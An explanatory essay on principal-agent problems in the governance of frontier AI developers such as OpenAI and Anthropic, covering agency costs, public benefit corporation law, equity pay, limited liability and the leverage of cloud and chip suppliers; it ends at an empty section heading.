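# Principal-agent problems in the corporate governance of AI developers, and their effect on competition

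## What is a principal-agent problem, and who are the parties in an AI company?

A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the agent) makes decisions on behalf of another (the principal) and the two want different things. Clients can have this problem with their lawyers, and voters with politicians. Economists have studied it most closely in large companies, where managers spend shareholders' money. Adam Smith complained in 1776 that company directors would never watch over other people's money as anxiously as partners watch over their own.

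Frontier AI developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level, face the same conflict. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, raise very large sums from investors and from the firms that sell them computing power. Each company has a board that oversees it and executives who run it. Both also adopted unusual legal structures because their founders doubted that pursuing profit would lead to safe AI. Deciding whether to release a model or test it for another month therefore involves several parties with different interests, all of whom are watching what rival companies do.

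### Agency costs

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) supplied the standard definitions. In an agency relationship, a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some decisions to them. If both act in their own interests, the agent will sometimes choose what the principal would not. The principal can spend money on watching and constraining the agent (monitoring), and the agent can spend money on limiting their own freedom to act, for instance by hiring independent auditors (bonding). Even then, what the agent does usually differs somewhat from what the principal would have wanted, and Jensen and Meckling call the value of that difference the residual loss. Agency cost is the sum of monitoring spending, bonding spending and the residual loss.

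Much of the difficulty comes from information asymmetry, meaning the agent knows things the principal does not. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) distinguishes the asymmetry before the agent starts work from the asymmetry afterwards. A job candidate knows more about their own weaknesses than the employer does and, once hired, knows more about how well they did the work. Both gaps tend to widen as the task gets more complex, and training a frontier model is among the most complex tasks a company can take on.

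Most economists use "corporate governance" to mean the ways companies address this problem. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *A Survey of Corporate Governance*, define it as the ways in which suppliers of finance assure themselves of a return on their investment. A contract covering every eventuality would solve the problem, but nobody can write one. Investors are poorly placed to make the decisions a contract leaves open, since they hired the manager for knowledge they lack, so most of those decisions fall to the manager. Small shareholders have little reason even to study the company, because each would do all the work and receive only a small part of the benefit.

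A small example shows how ownership changes the manager's choice. Suppose a perk, say a lavish office, costs the company 100 and is worth 10 to the manager. A manager who owns 3% of the company bears 3 of the cost, enjoys a benefit of 10, and takes the perk. A manager who owns 20% bears 20 and declines it. In general the manager takes the perk whenever

$$b > s \times C$$

where *b* is the benefit to the manager, *s* the manager's share of the company and *C* the cost to the company. Here the tipping point is a share of 10%.

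Jensen and Meckling showed that if investors expect the perk, the founder who sells them shares pays for the office through a lower share price. Say the company is worth 1,000 without the perk, and a founder who owns all of it sells 97%. Buyers who expect the perk value the company at 900 and pay 873. The founder ends up with 873 in cash, shares worth 27 and an office worth 10, for a total of 910. A founder who could credibly promise to skip the office would end up with 1,000, and so should be willing to pay up to 90 for an arrangement that makes the promise believable. On this account, founders accept boards and auditors partly out of self-interest.

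The result depends on investors pricing governance correctly, which they may not try to do. In The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, described many calls from investment managers before the company's stock market listing in November 2026, and said few of their questions concerned its governance. This is one person's impression, but it is hard to square with the idea that investors carefully discount shares based on who controls what.

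*The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that the perk problem matters much at companies this size. Its example is a chief executive whose whole wealth is a 5% stake in a $1 billion company, and who is considering a worthless $100 million investment for the glory of it. The investment would cost the executive $5 million, a tenth of their wealth, and few people would give up that much for glory. At Anthropic, each of the seven co-founders held about 3.2% of the main class of shares after the listing, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so wasting a billion dollars would cost each of them roughly $30 million. No office is worth that much, but being the person who built a world-changing technology, or who made sure that it went well, might be. Benefits of that kind therefore seem the more plausible source of agency costs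 at an AI developer.

A manager's ownership stake is also a weak defence against self-dealing. A manager who takes a dollar from the company gains the full dollar and loses only their share of it, so the theft is profitable at any stake below 100%. According to Ma and Shleifer, the view that only the law can stop this dates to the 1930s.

### Who decides what, and what the law asks of them

Most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, incorporate in the state of Delaware, whose company law gives shareholders less power than the word "owner" suggests. Shareholders elect directors, vote on some major transactions such as mergers, and can sell their shares or sue. The board of directors holds the legal authority to manage the company. In practice it sets long-term strategy, hires and fires the top executives and supervises them. The executives make nearly all the other decisions,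 including most of those about what to build and when to ship it. (Economists call directors the agents of shareholders, but they use the word more loosely than lawyers do. Shareholders cannot simply give a board orders.)

Directors owe the company and its stockholders fiduciary duties, which Delaware's guide, *The Delaware Way*, divides into loyalty and care. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company and keeping personal interests out of decisions. It also forbids directors to break the law for profit. Care means reading the material information critically before deciding. Courts enforce the duty of care only in cases of gross negligence, and a company's charter may exempt directors from paying damages for careless decisions.

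The business judgment rule also protects directors. If most of them had no conflicting interest, informed themselves and acted in good faith, a court will not second-guess their decision, even if it turned out badly. If a majority had a conflict, the rule may not apply, and the directors must generally show that the deal was fair to the company. The law is therefore fairly good at policing theft but does little about ambition or poor judgment. A board that carefully considers a risky model release is about as safe from a lawsuit if it approves the release as if it delays it.

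Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider other groups' interests only to the extent that doing so benefits stockholders financially, as Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains. The public benefit corporation (PBC), a form that both OpenAI and Anthropic now use, removes this limit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors of a PBC must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

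The duty to balance is weaker than it sounds, because the same statute provides that directors owe no duty to the outside beneficiaries. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. For a company valued at more than a trillion dollars, listing lowers the threshold from tens of billions of dollars to $2 million. A director satisfies the duty with any informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve.

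Delaware's Court of Chancery first applied these provisions to directors' duties in July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) summarises the case, in which a private PBC raised money from two existing investors on terms that would lift their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best price for stockholders. The judge held that PBC directors must instead balance a wider set of interests, found the statute's protection for directors sufficient and dismissed the claims. The PBC form therefore allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but does little to make them do so. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) argue in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* that the form does not do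 much to restrain even a company that treats the public benefit as a pretext.

If directors have this much freedom, it matters a great deal who picks them. Companies settle this mainly through share classes. A company can issue several kinds of stock, some carrying only a right to profits and others only votes. Anthropic has five classes, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes two that carry only control rights, one for the founders and one for a trust. In the perk example, the manager's incentives depend on their share of the profits, but their job security depends on votes. A manager with 3% of the profits and a majority of the votes therefore has a small owner's incentives and a large owner's job security. Partly for this reason, much of the theory that Ma and Shleifer review favours one vote per share.

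### The parties

The table sets out who has a stake in a frontier AI developer and how each can press its case.

| Party | What it contributes | What it wants | How it can press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture investors | Early money | A large return when the company lists or sells | Board seats, vetoes attached to preferred shares |
| Public investors | Money, through the stock market | A rising share price | Votes, where their shares carry them; selling |
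| Cloud and chip suppliers | Computing power, often money too | Sales of their own products as well as a return | Withholding supply or finance |
| Board | Oversight | Varies with who appoints the directors | Hiring and firing executives |
| Mission guardian | Oversight on behalf of outsiders | The company's public purpose | Appointing and removing directors |
| Founders | Ideas and leadership | Wealth, influence, their own vision of AI | Special voting shares, the loyalty of staff |
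| Staff paid in equity | Scarce skills | Valuable shares, work they believe in | Leaving, especially together |
| The public | Custom, and exposure to the risks | Useful AI without serious harm | Regulation and politics |

Venture investors are well protected. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes their usual package as board seats and preferred shares, which carry a prior claim on payouts and often a veto over major decisions. In a typical startup, these investors together hold most of the votes, so the board in effect answers to them.

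Several parties hold more than one role. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Microsoft therefore gains from Anthropic's spending as well as its profits, while an ordinary shareholder gains only from the profits. Employees can also be shareholders. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion between two employee share sales roughly a year apart, which raised the value of its employees' holdings. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) calls such parties "superstakeholders" because they hold equity like investors and could also cripple the company by leaving.

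The mission guardian is a person or body that has power over the company, does not answer to investors, and is meant to protect the company's public purpose. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake and elects a majority of the board. OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints and can remove the directors of the for-profit company. A guardian is also an agent, and its principal is humanity, which cannot hire it, read its minutes or dismiss it. By Jensen and Meckling's reasoning, this arrangement is alarming, and its defenders have to hope that the guardians' character and reputation can replace the monitoring used elsewhere.

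### Failing investors and harming outsiders

In the perk example, the manager takes something from the owners, so the loss stays inside the company. AI safety mostly raises a different problem, which economists call an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the company and does not show up in its profit. If a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, much of the damage falls on people who have no shares in the company and no contract with it. A company can cause this kind of harm even if its managers are perfectly loyal, it wastes nothing and its investors are happy. Limited liability makes the problem worse because shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however large the damage.

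Fixing one of these two problems might not fix the other, though people often group both under "bad governance". Take the manager from the perk example, and suppose that releasing a model early would earn the company 100 and do 300 of harm to outsiders. The manager would give up 10 to avoid causing that harm. With a 3% stake, the manager would gain only 3 from the release, and so holds the model back. With a 20% stake, the manager would gain 20, and so releases it. The release causes a net loss to society of 200, even though the same stake solved the problem of the lavish office. For the investors, the agency problem arises when the manager has the 3% stake, because the manager's wish to avoid harm costs them 97, their share of the forgone 100. This is consistent with the theory, since Jensen and Meckling include charitable contributions in their list of the non-financial benefits that managers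 enjoy at owners' expense.

The example assumes a manager with scruples. If the manager instead wants to win a race or build the biggest model regardless of return, investors who insist on getting their money back may restrain the manager and protect outsiders as well. Which case is more common at AI developers is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between companies and change over time.

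Takeovers show the same tension on a larger scale. Many economists think the threat of a takeover discourages lazy management, because if executives waste money, the share price falls and a bidder can buy the company and replace them. As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales noticed that this threat also pushes companies to give up their scruples. Imagine a company that forgoes some profit to avoid polluting. A bidder who plans to pollute offers shareholders a higher price for their shares. Each small shareholder may prefer the clean company, but knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, feels little responsibility for it, and sells. Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate this and start polluting before a bidder appears. Hart and Zingales call this gradual loss of a company's social commitments under pressure to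 make profit "amoral drift".

Ma and Shleifer doubt part of this. They argue that shareholders who really cared about such goals would pay more for the shares of companies that pursued them, which would shrink the conflict with market value. They read the evidence on shareholder activism as showing that most shareholders mainly want value. They may well be right, but then a board that listens more closely to its shareholders will hear mostly about money, which is little help to outsiders.

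The obvious response is to shield the board from investors, as a mission guardian does, but this brings back the first problem. Anthropic warned buyers in its listing documents that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A board that is free to turn down profit for humanity's sake can also turn it down out of vanity or error, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that few people are in a position to object. They also report some evidence that the problem may be smaller than theory predicts. In Denmark and elsewhere in Europe, charitable foundations own and control ordinary businesses, and studies generally find that these do about as well financially as comparable companies, often with somewhat less risk. More limited evidence suggests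 that they also do less social harm. However, these findings come from businesses that did not need to raise tens of billions of dollars from outsiders to keep up with their rivals.

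## How do funding and pay affect appetite for risk?

How much risk a company takes depends partly on who loses when a bet fails. Frontier AI developers have raised much of their money by selling shares, and limited liability caps what shareholders can lose. Suppose a developer whose equity is worth 200 is deciding whether to launch a model. With probability 0.9 the launch earns 100. With probability 0.1 it does 2,000 of harm to outsiders, who win damages in court. In that case the company pays its 200 and goes bankrupt, and the victims bear the other 1,800. The owners expect

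$$0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 200 = +70$$

while society as a whole expects

$$0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 2{,}000 = -110$$

The owners approve the launch, although society would be better off without it. This is moral hazard, in which people take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. The example assumes a favorable case for the victims, in which a court traces the harm to the company and takes everything it has. If no court does, the owners' expected payoff is +90.

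Limited liability also weakens owners' incentive to pay for precautions. Suppose safety work costing 40 would cut the chance of harm from 10% to 1%. With that work, society's expected gain from the launch would be 39. The owners' expected gain would be 57 with the work and 70 without it, so they skip it.

In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) studied a Supreme Court decision that gave some American parent companies stronger protection from the cost of cleaning up after their subsidiaries. Those subsidiaries' plants then emitted 5% to 9% more toxic waste, relative to other plants. They do not seem to have produced more goods, and the evidence suggests that they spent less on equipment to reduce pollution. The incentive to economise on safety may be stronger at an AI developer, because investigators can usually trace a chemical spill to a factory more easily than they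 could trace a cyberattack to a model.

### Why investors tolerate long odds

An owner whose wealth is all in one company might refuse the launch anyway, because it carries a 10% chance of ruin. A venture fund spreads its money across many startups, so it has less reason to refuse. For example, each startup might have a choice between a cautious plan that makes it worth 20 for certain and a gamble that makes it worth 300 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth 30 on average, but a founder who takes it has a 90% chance of ending up with nothing. If a fund owns 20 such companies whose outcomes are independent, and they all gamble, it has an 88% chance of at least one success. Its expected total is 600, compared with 400 under the cautious plan.

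Real venture returns are about this lopsided, with a few investments producing most of the profit. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) argues that this explains why venture investors have become indulgent towards founders. The fund wants gambles that the founder is reluctant to take, so it offers a tacit bargain. The founder pursues the risky strategy and in return gets some cash early if the company grows, job security if it struggles and a soft landing if it fails. Some funds have adopted policies against removing founders, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Have Venture Capitalists Become So Founder Friendly*. People outside the bargain bear some of the risk without compensation.

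Anthropic's founders have sold some of their shares early. In April 2026 the company arranged for insiders to sell shares at $25.91 each, and Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* lists chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, among the sellers. Each of the seven founders then sold about 3.4 million shares in the November listing, according to Financial Express. At the offer price of $83, that comes to roughly $280 million each before tax and fees. This was only 1.4% of each founder's holding, so nearly all of their wealth still depends on the company. But the proceeds are enough for each founder to live comfortably whatever happens to the rest, which is the effect Broughman and Wansley's bargain relies on.

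CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Litigation Against Venture Capital in the Unicorn Era* (2026) defends venture investing. It lists much the same features, including limited monitoring and tolerance for failure, and credits them with remarkable success in supporting innovation. This defence seems right for most startups, where failure means that backers lose money and staff lose their jobs. It is weaker when a failure could also seriously harm people who never invested.

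### Paying for what the company can measure

Employees, rather than investors, train and test models, and their pay influences which tasks get their attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters said that teachers would work harder, while critics said that they would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The critics' point applies to any job in which the employer can measure only some of what it wants.

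Suppose an engineer divides effort between product work, *e₁*, and safety work, *e₂*. The company can count features shipped and revenue earned, so it rewards product work at a rate *a₁*. It can hardly measure accidents that did not happen. The reward for safety work, *a₂*, therefore consists mostly of professional pride and the good opinion of colleagues. (Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for motives like these. People in their model do some work without any bonus.) The engineer chooses the efforts that maximise

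$$a_1 e_1 + a_2 e_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1^2 + e_2^2) - 0.5\,e_1 e_2$$

The last term is the important assumption. It makes effort on either task costlier the more the engineer does of the other, as happens when both compete for the same working day. At the best choice, the reward for a little more of each task equals its extra cost:

$$a_1 = e_1 + 0.5\,e_2 \qquad a_2 = e_2 + 0.5\,e_1$$

Solving for safety effort gives

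$$e_2 = \frac{a_2 - 0.5\,a_1}{0.75}$$

The product incentive enters with a minus sign. The table holds the safety incentive at 0.6 and raises the product incentive.

| Product incentive | Product effort | Safety effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 1.07 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |

When the product incentive rises from 0.6 to 1.0, the engineer's safety effort falls by two-thirds, even though nobody cut the reward for safety or told the engineer to neglect it. A manager who looked only at total effort would miss this fall and think the higher incentive had worked.

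Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, with these costs, a company that measures product work exactly should set the product incentive at the value of a unit of product work minus half the value of a unit of safety work. With values of 1 and 0.8, the best incentive is 0.6. Once a unit of safety work is worth twice as much as a unit of product work, the best incentive is zero and the company should pay a flat salary. These are values to the company, so if the benefits of safety go entirely to outsiders, a profit-seeking owner counts them as zero, sets the incentive at 1.0, and sees no problem with the outcome in the second row of the table.

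The result reverses if the two kinds of work help each other. If the last term has the opposite sign, so that effort on one task makes the other easier, the same rise in the product incentive increases safety effort from 1.20 to 1.47. Some AI work is probably like this. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Anthropic's listing documents describe capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing", according to The Straits Times. But in the same documents, the company explains that it chose not to build image and video generators so that it could direct its computing power towards research and safety, which implies that safety and products compete at least for computing power.

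Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work so that some people do the measurable tasks under strong incentives and others do the rest under weak incentives. A separate safety team on fixed salaries would fit this advice. But AI developers generally pay in shares, which reward everyone for the same thing, an increase in the company's value.

In a company as large as Anthropic, shares should have little effect on an engineer's daily work but a large effect on which side they take in a company-wide argument about a launch. The average employee holds about 0.003% of the company, so work that adds $1 million to its value earns them about $30 through their shares, while a decision that adds $10 billion earns them about $300,000. Promotions and bonuses are more likely to influence daily work.

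### Amoral drift

The threat of a takeover can also make a company less careful, through amoral drift. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, give each shareholder a weight λ, between 0 and 1, on harm to outsiders. A shareholder votes for the clean option if

$$\pi_{clean} > \pi_{dirty} - \lambda d$$

where the π terms are profits and *d* is the harm. In their example the clean option earns 100 and does no harm, while the dirty one earns 150 and does 60 of harm. Anyone with λ above 5/6 votes clean.

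Suppose every shareholder has a λ of 0.9, so the clean option would win any vote. A bidder who cares only about money offers 120 for the company and announces that if it wins control, it will force out the remaining shareholders at 110. Each shareholder does better by selling, because holding out brings only 110 if the bid succeeds, and a shareholder who expects it to fail can sell at 120 and buy back at 100. Everyone sells, and no one feels responsible because no single sale decides the outcome. The bidder then makes 30 by running the company dirty.

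A well-meaning bidder would lose at least 50 by reversing this, since buying the dirty company costs at least 150 and running it clean earns 100. Companies therefore move only from clean to dirty. This assumes that people take no satisfaction in stopping harm they did not cause, which seems too strong, since philanthropists often pay to do so. Doing it at a frontier AI developer would take a great deal of money.

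Hart and Zingales themselves think that American law has mostly closed this route. Delaware's courts have made it hard to force out holdouts at a much lower price, and companies' defences against hostile bids now require a bidder to win something like a vote. Hart and Zingales expect some drift to continue because many directors wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value. Neither mechanism looks strong at Anthropic. A single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes, and the directors of a PBC have no duty to maximise shareholder value even on the strictest reading of the law.

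Hart and Zingales describe several defences for founders who want to stay clean, including shares with extra votes, a mission written into the charter, a board that chooses its own successors, and ownership by a charitable foundation. OpenAI and Anthropic have drawn heavily on this list. Hart and Zingales doubted that courts would enforce a mission, and warned that a self-perpetuating board suits a charity better than a business, where being unable to remove a bad manager does more harm.

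In Hart and Zingales's model, competition can make shareholders more willing to refuse dirty production. Suppose a company can make 50 units, at a cost of 6 each if dirty and 8 each if clean. At a price of 10, it earns 200 with the dirty method and 100 with the clean one, so shareholders give up 100 by refusing to be dirty. If dirty rivals push the price down to 7, the dirty method earns only 50 and a clean company has to close. Refusing now means giving up only 50, so shareholders need less concern for outsiders to do it. The people who work there may be less willing than shareholders to see the company close, and Hart and Zingales concede that a wish to keep it alive could lead it to choose the dirty method after all.

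### Staff and suppliers as the stronger force

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* traces the pressure for profit to staff and suppliers rather than shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures to stop ordinary shareholders from pushing the board towards profit. But they were young companies without much cash, so they paid scarce researchers and, in OpenAI's case, Microsoft partly with claims on future profits. An employee on a plain salary tends to favour caution, because the salary continues only if the company survives. An employee with shares also gains if a risky project succeeds, and so may accept a higher chance of failure. On this view, the staff and suppliers who hold such claims, whom the chapter calls superstakeholders, want what shareholders want and have more power to get it.

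The chapter's main evidence is the 2023 revolt of OpenAI's staff against their board, though it acknowledges that its explanation of the revolt is partly speculative. Its general argument about leverage is persuasive. OpenAI's board could survive a shareholder's complaint because the shareholder had already handed over the money, but it needed its researchers every day.

The explanation that startups pay in shares because they lack cash no longer fits Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the listing documents that the company had $131 billion on hand. Protos reports that Anthropic's board approved new stock awards worth $5.8 billion after June 2026, an amount the company could have paid in cash many times over. It may have concluded that rivals would outbid it for staff who expect shares, or it may value the effect of shares on loyalty.

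### What the staff own

At the offer price in Anthropic's listing, its roughly 5,300 employees held shares and options worth $232 billion, according to Compton (2026) in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. That is about $44 million each on average, but the distribution is less certain. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimated that 96% of staff hold more than $1 million and about 600 people hold more than $100 million, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Another firm, Sacra, estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million in vested equity, which they would keep if they left. Sacra's estimate is lower partly because it counts only vested equity, and both estimates come from models.

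The June 2026 listing of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, reportedly made millionaires of about 4,400 of its 22,000 employees, or a fifth of the workforce, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. Less information is available about OpenAI, but by the end of 2024 it was moving towards more frequent share sales to satisfy current and former staff.

Staff at Anthropic had some chances to sell shares before the listing, but for now most of their wealth is still in the company. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes the company's 2025 offer to buy back up to 20% of the shares of people with at least two years' service, with a limit of $2 million each. In the April 2026 sale, staff could sell at $25.91 a share. New investors paid the equivalent of $58.90 a month later, which gave staff little encouragement to sell early. At the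 listing, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and they can sell up to another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026.

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give 80% of their equity to charity. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values this pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. If the founders fulfil it, each would keep about $4 billion. The article also quotes the historian Benjamin Soskis, who thinks few technology executives have managed to give away fortunes on this scale. Staff have also made pledges, which TechCrunch estimated at about $23 billion, with a further $53 billion in matching gifts from the company, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

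The matching scheme may make employees care more about the share price, even though they give shares away. An employee hired before mid-May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three for every one donated. If someone with 100,000 vested shares pledges 50,000, the company adds 150,000, so the charities receive 200,000 and the employee keeps 50,000. An employee who cares about those charities as much as about their own bank balance then has an interest in 250,000 shares instead of 100,000, at least until the charities sell. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to groups working on AI safety and to causes favoured by effective altruists, who try to do the most good per dollar, so an employee who worries about AI may have an unusually good reason to want Anthropic's shares to rise.

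Planning to give away wealth may also make a person more willing to take risks. Most rich people have reason to protect their first billion dollars because a second would add little to their comfort. But a second billion given to malaria prevention may save nearly as many lives as the first, so donors who value their wealth for the good it can do should accept gambles with their equity that an ordinary billionaire would turn down.

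### Do owners with more to lose take more care?

The strongest counterargument is that a valuable company has a lot to protect. In the launch example, the owners could lose only 200. If customers' trust and future earnings make the company worth 1,000, and the disaster would still wipe it out, the owners' expected loss of 100 exceeds their expected gain of 90, so they decline. They would launch only if the company were worth less than 900. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed, which makes it very different from the startup with nothing to lose that venture investors have in mind.

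The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's staff. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. When the shares are worth little more than that, the holder gains if the company succeeds and loses almost nothing if it fails. Anthropic's employees hold options with an average exercise price of $2.91, and the shares are now at $83, so they would lose almost as much as shareholders if the price fell. The chapter's claim that equity makes employees favour risk therefore fits them less well now than it did in 2023.

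However, future earnings make owners careful only about events that threaten those earnings. Delay can threaten them as accidents can, which gives owners a reason to hurry. The company worth 1,000 in the earlier example expects to lose 10 by launching. If waiting carries a 2% chance that a rival takes the whole market, its expected loss from waiting is 20, so launching is the better choice. In Mowshowitz's reading of its listing documents, Anthropic has told investors about a similar pressure, saying that its core plan is to use AI to build better AI and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

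A company's size also gives little protection against the worst cases. Suppose the launch has a 1% chance of doing 20,000 of harm. The owners of the company worth 1,000 expect 99 − 10 = +89, while society expects 99 − 200 = −101. Future earnings should make a company careful about harms that are fairly likely and no larger than its own value. They give it much less reason to guard against a rare catastrophe, which many people at these companies say they fear most.

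### Staff who put safety first

Some employees have acted against their financial interest. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After the policy tying shares to this promise became public, OpenAI dropped it.

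Other departures are harder to see as financial sacrifices. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 to pursue their own approach to AI safety, and each now holds about $20 billion in shares, though nobody could have counted on that at the time. Since then, safety-minded researchers have been able to leave one developer for another that also pays in equity, so such a resignation is weak evidence of whether they would give up money for safety.

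Anthropic has lost very few people, and Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, told CNN that staff understood what they might give up by leaving, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. Benson runs a market in private shares, so he may be inclined to see money as the reason they stay. Staff who believe in the company's mission would also stay, and the attrition figures don't separate the two motives.

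A few principled resignations are also compatible with the superstakeholder argument, which requires only that most staff put the share price first when it matters. They may even strengthen the argument, because if the people most worried about safety leave first, the remaining staff will be less worried on average, and the board will face a more united workforce the next time it wants to slow down.

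As employees become wealthier, their equity could eventually have less influence over their decisions. Staff options had gained $119 billion on paper by the end of September 2026, of which $73 billion had vested. An employee who has sold $10 million of shares can more easily afford to resign on principle, or to object loudly and risk dismissal, than a colleague whose $10 million is still on paper. Many of Anthropic's staff will be free to sell much more from spring 2027.

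## What influence do cloud and chip companies gain by financing AI developers?

Cloud and chip companies that own shares in an AI developer are superstakeholders, and they profit from its spending as well as its success. Suppose a cloud company invests 10 in a developer for a 10% stake, and the developer spends all of it on the company's cloud services, which cost 6 to provide. The cloud company makes 4 in profit on the sale, so its stake has effectively cost 6. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, call this circular spending in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) and suggest that cloud companies may use it to limit their losses. The saving shrinks when computing is scarce, because the cloud company could have sold that capacity to someone else.

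Earning twice gives the supplier different interests from other shareholders. Suppose the developer is considering another 20 of computing that would add only 15 to its value. An ordinary investor with a 10% stake would lose 0.5 and oppose the purchase. The supplier loses the same 0.5 on its shares but makes 8 on the sale. In general, it gains from extra spending whenever

$$m \times P > s \times L$$

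where *m* is its profit margin, *P* the size of the purchase, *s* its share of the developer and *L* the value the developer loses. A supplier without shares would favour the purchase slightly more, so the stake makes it a better supplier from the developer's point of view. It is still a poor representative of the other investors.

### The hold-up problem

A supplier can also gain power over a developer without owning shares in it. Suppose a developer pays a supplier 100 a year for computing that it could buy elsewhere for the same price. Once the developer has built its software around the supplier's chips, switching would cost it 30, so the supplier can raise the next year's bill to almost 130 before the developer would save money by leaving. Economists call this hold-up, where one party makes an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship and the other uses this to renegotiate.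 The supplier could also ask for something other than money, such as early access to a new model.

A developer that expects this can insist on a long contract at a fixed price. The supplier also faces a hold-up problem, because it may build a data centre for one customer who then threatens to leave. It therefore asks for payment whether or not the customer uses the capacity. The supplier's risk is probably smaller than the developer's. One cloud company said in an internal document, which FTC staff obtained, that it could resell the equipment or use it internally if its partner ran out of money.

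Switching cloud providers is slow as well as expensive. OpenAI agreed to adopt Microsoft's Azure cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later, according to FTC staff. Amazon and Google each rent out chips of their own design that no other cloud offers, so a developer that relies on those chips has to replace them when it switches clouds. Anthropic warned investors that moving its work would be "costly, time-consuming", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The delay may matter more than the expense to a developer that thinks it is in a race.

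### OpenAI and its backers

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the two companies reaffirmed the arrangement in 2023. By October 2024 Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion. It had also built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI and acquired a right to a share of OpenAI's profits, up to a reported $92 billion.

Microsoft's formal power over OpenAI's board was slight. For a time it had a non-voting observer at board meetings, but it gave up that seat in July 2024. Its licence to OpenAI's technology gave it more influence, because a supplier that can continue without its customer has a strong negotiating position. In November 2023, while OpenAI's board and staff were fighting over who should run the company, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people and computing to continue the work itself.

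The terms have since loosened. Under an agreement the companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI and kept its licence until 2032, but gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The Croatian news site tportal, in *Novi moćan AI savez*, valued the stake at about $135 billion. A revision in April 2026 made the licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell its products through other clouds. In return, Microsoft now keeps all the revenue that Azure earns from OpenAI's models instead of passing on 20%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*.

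OpenAI found new backers on similar terms. In February 2026 it announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. Amazon agreed to pay $15 billion at first and the rest once OpenAI met certain conditions. OpenAI also committed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud, twice what Amazon had promised to invest. SoftBank is also a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre project.

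### Anthropic and its suppliers

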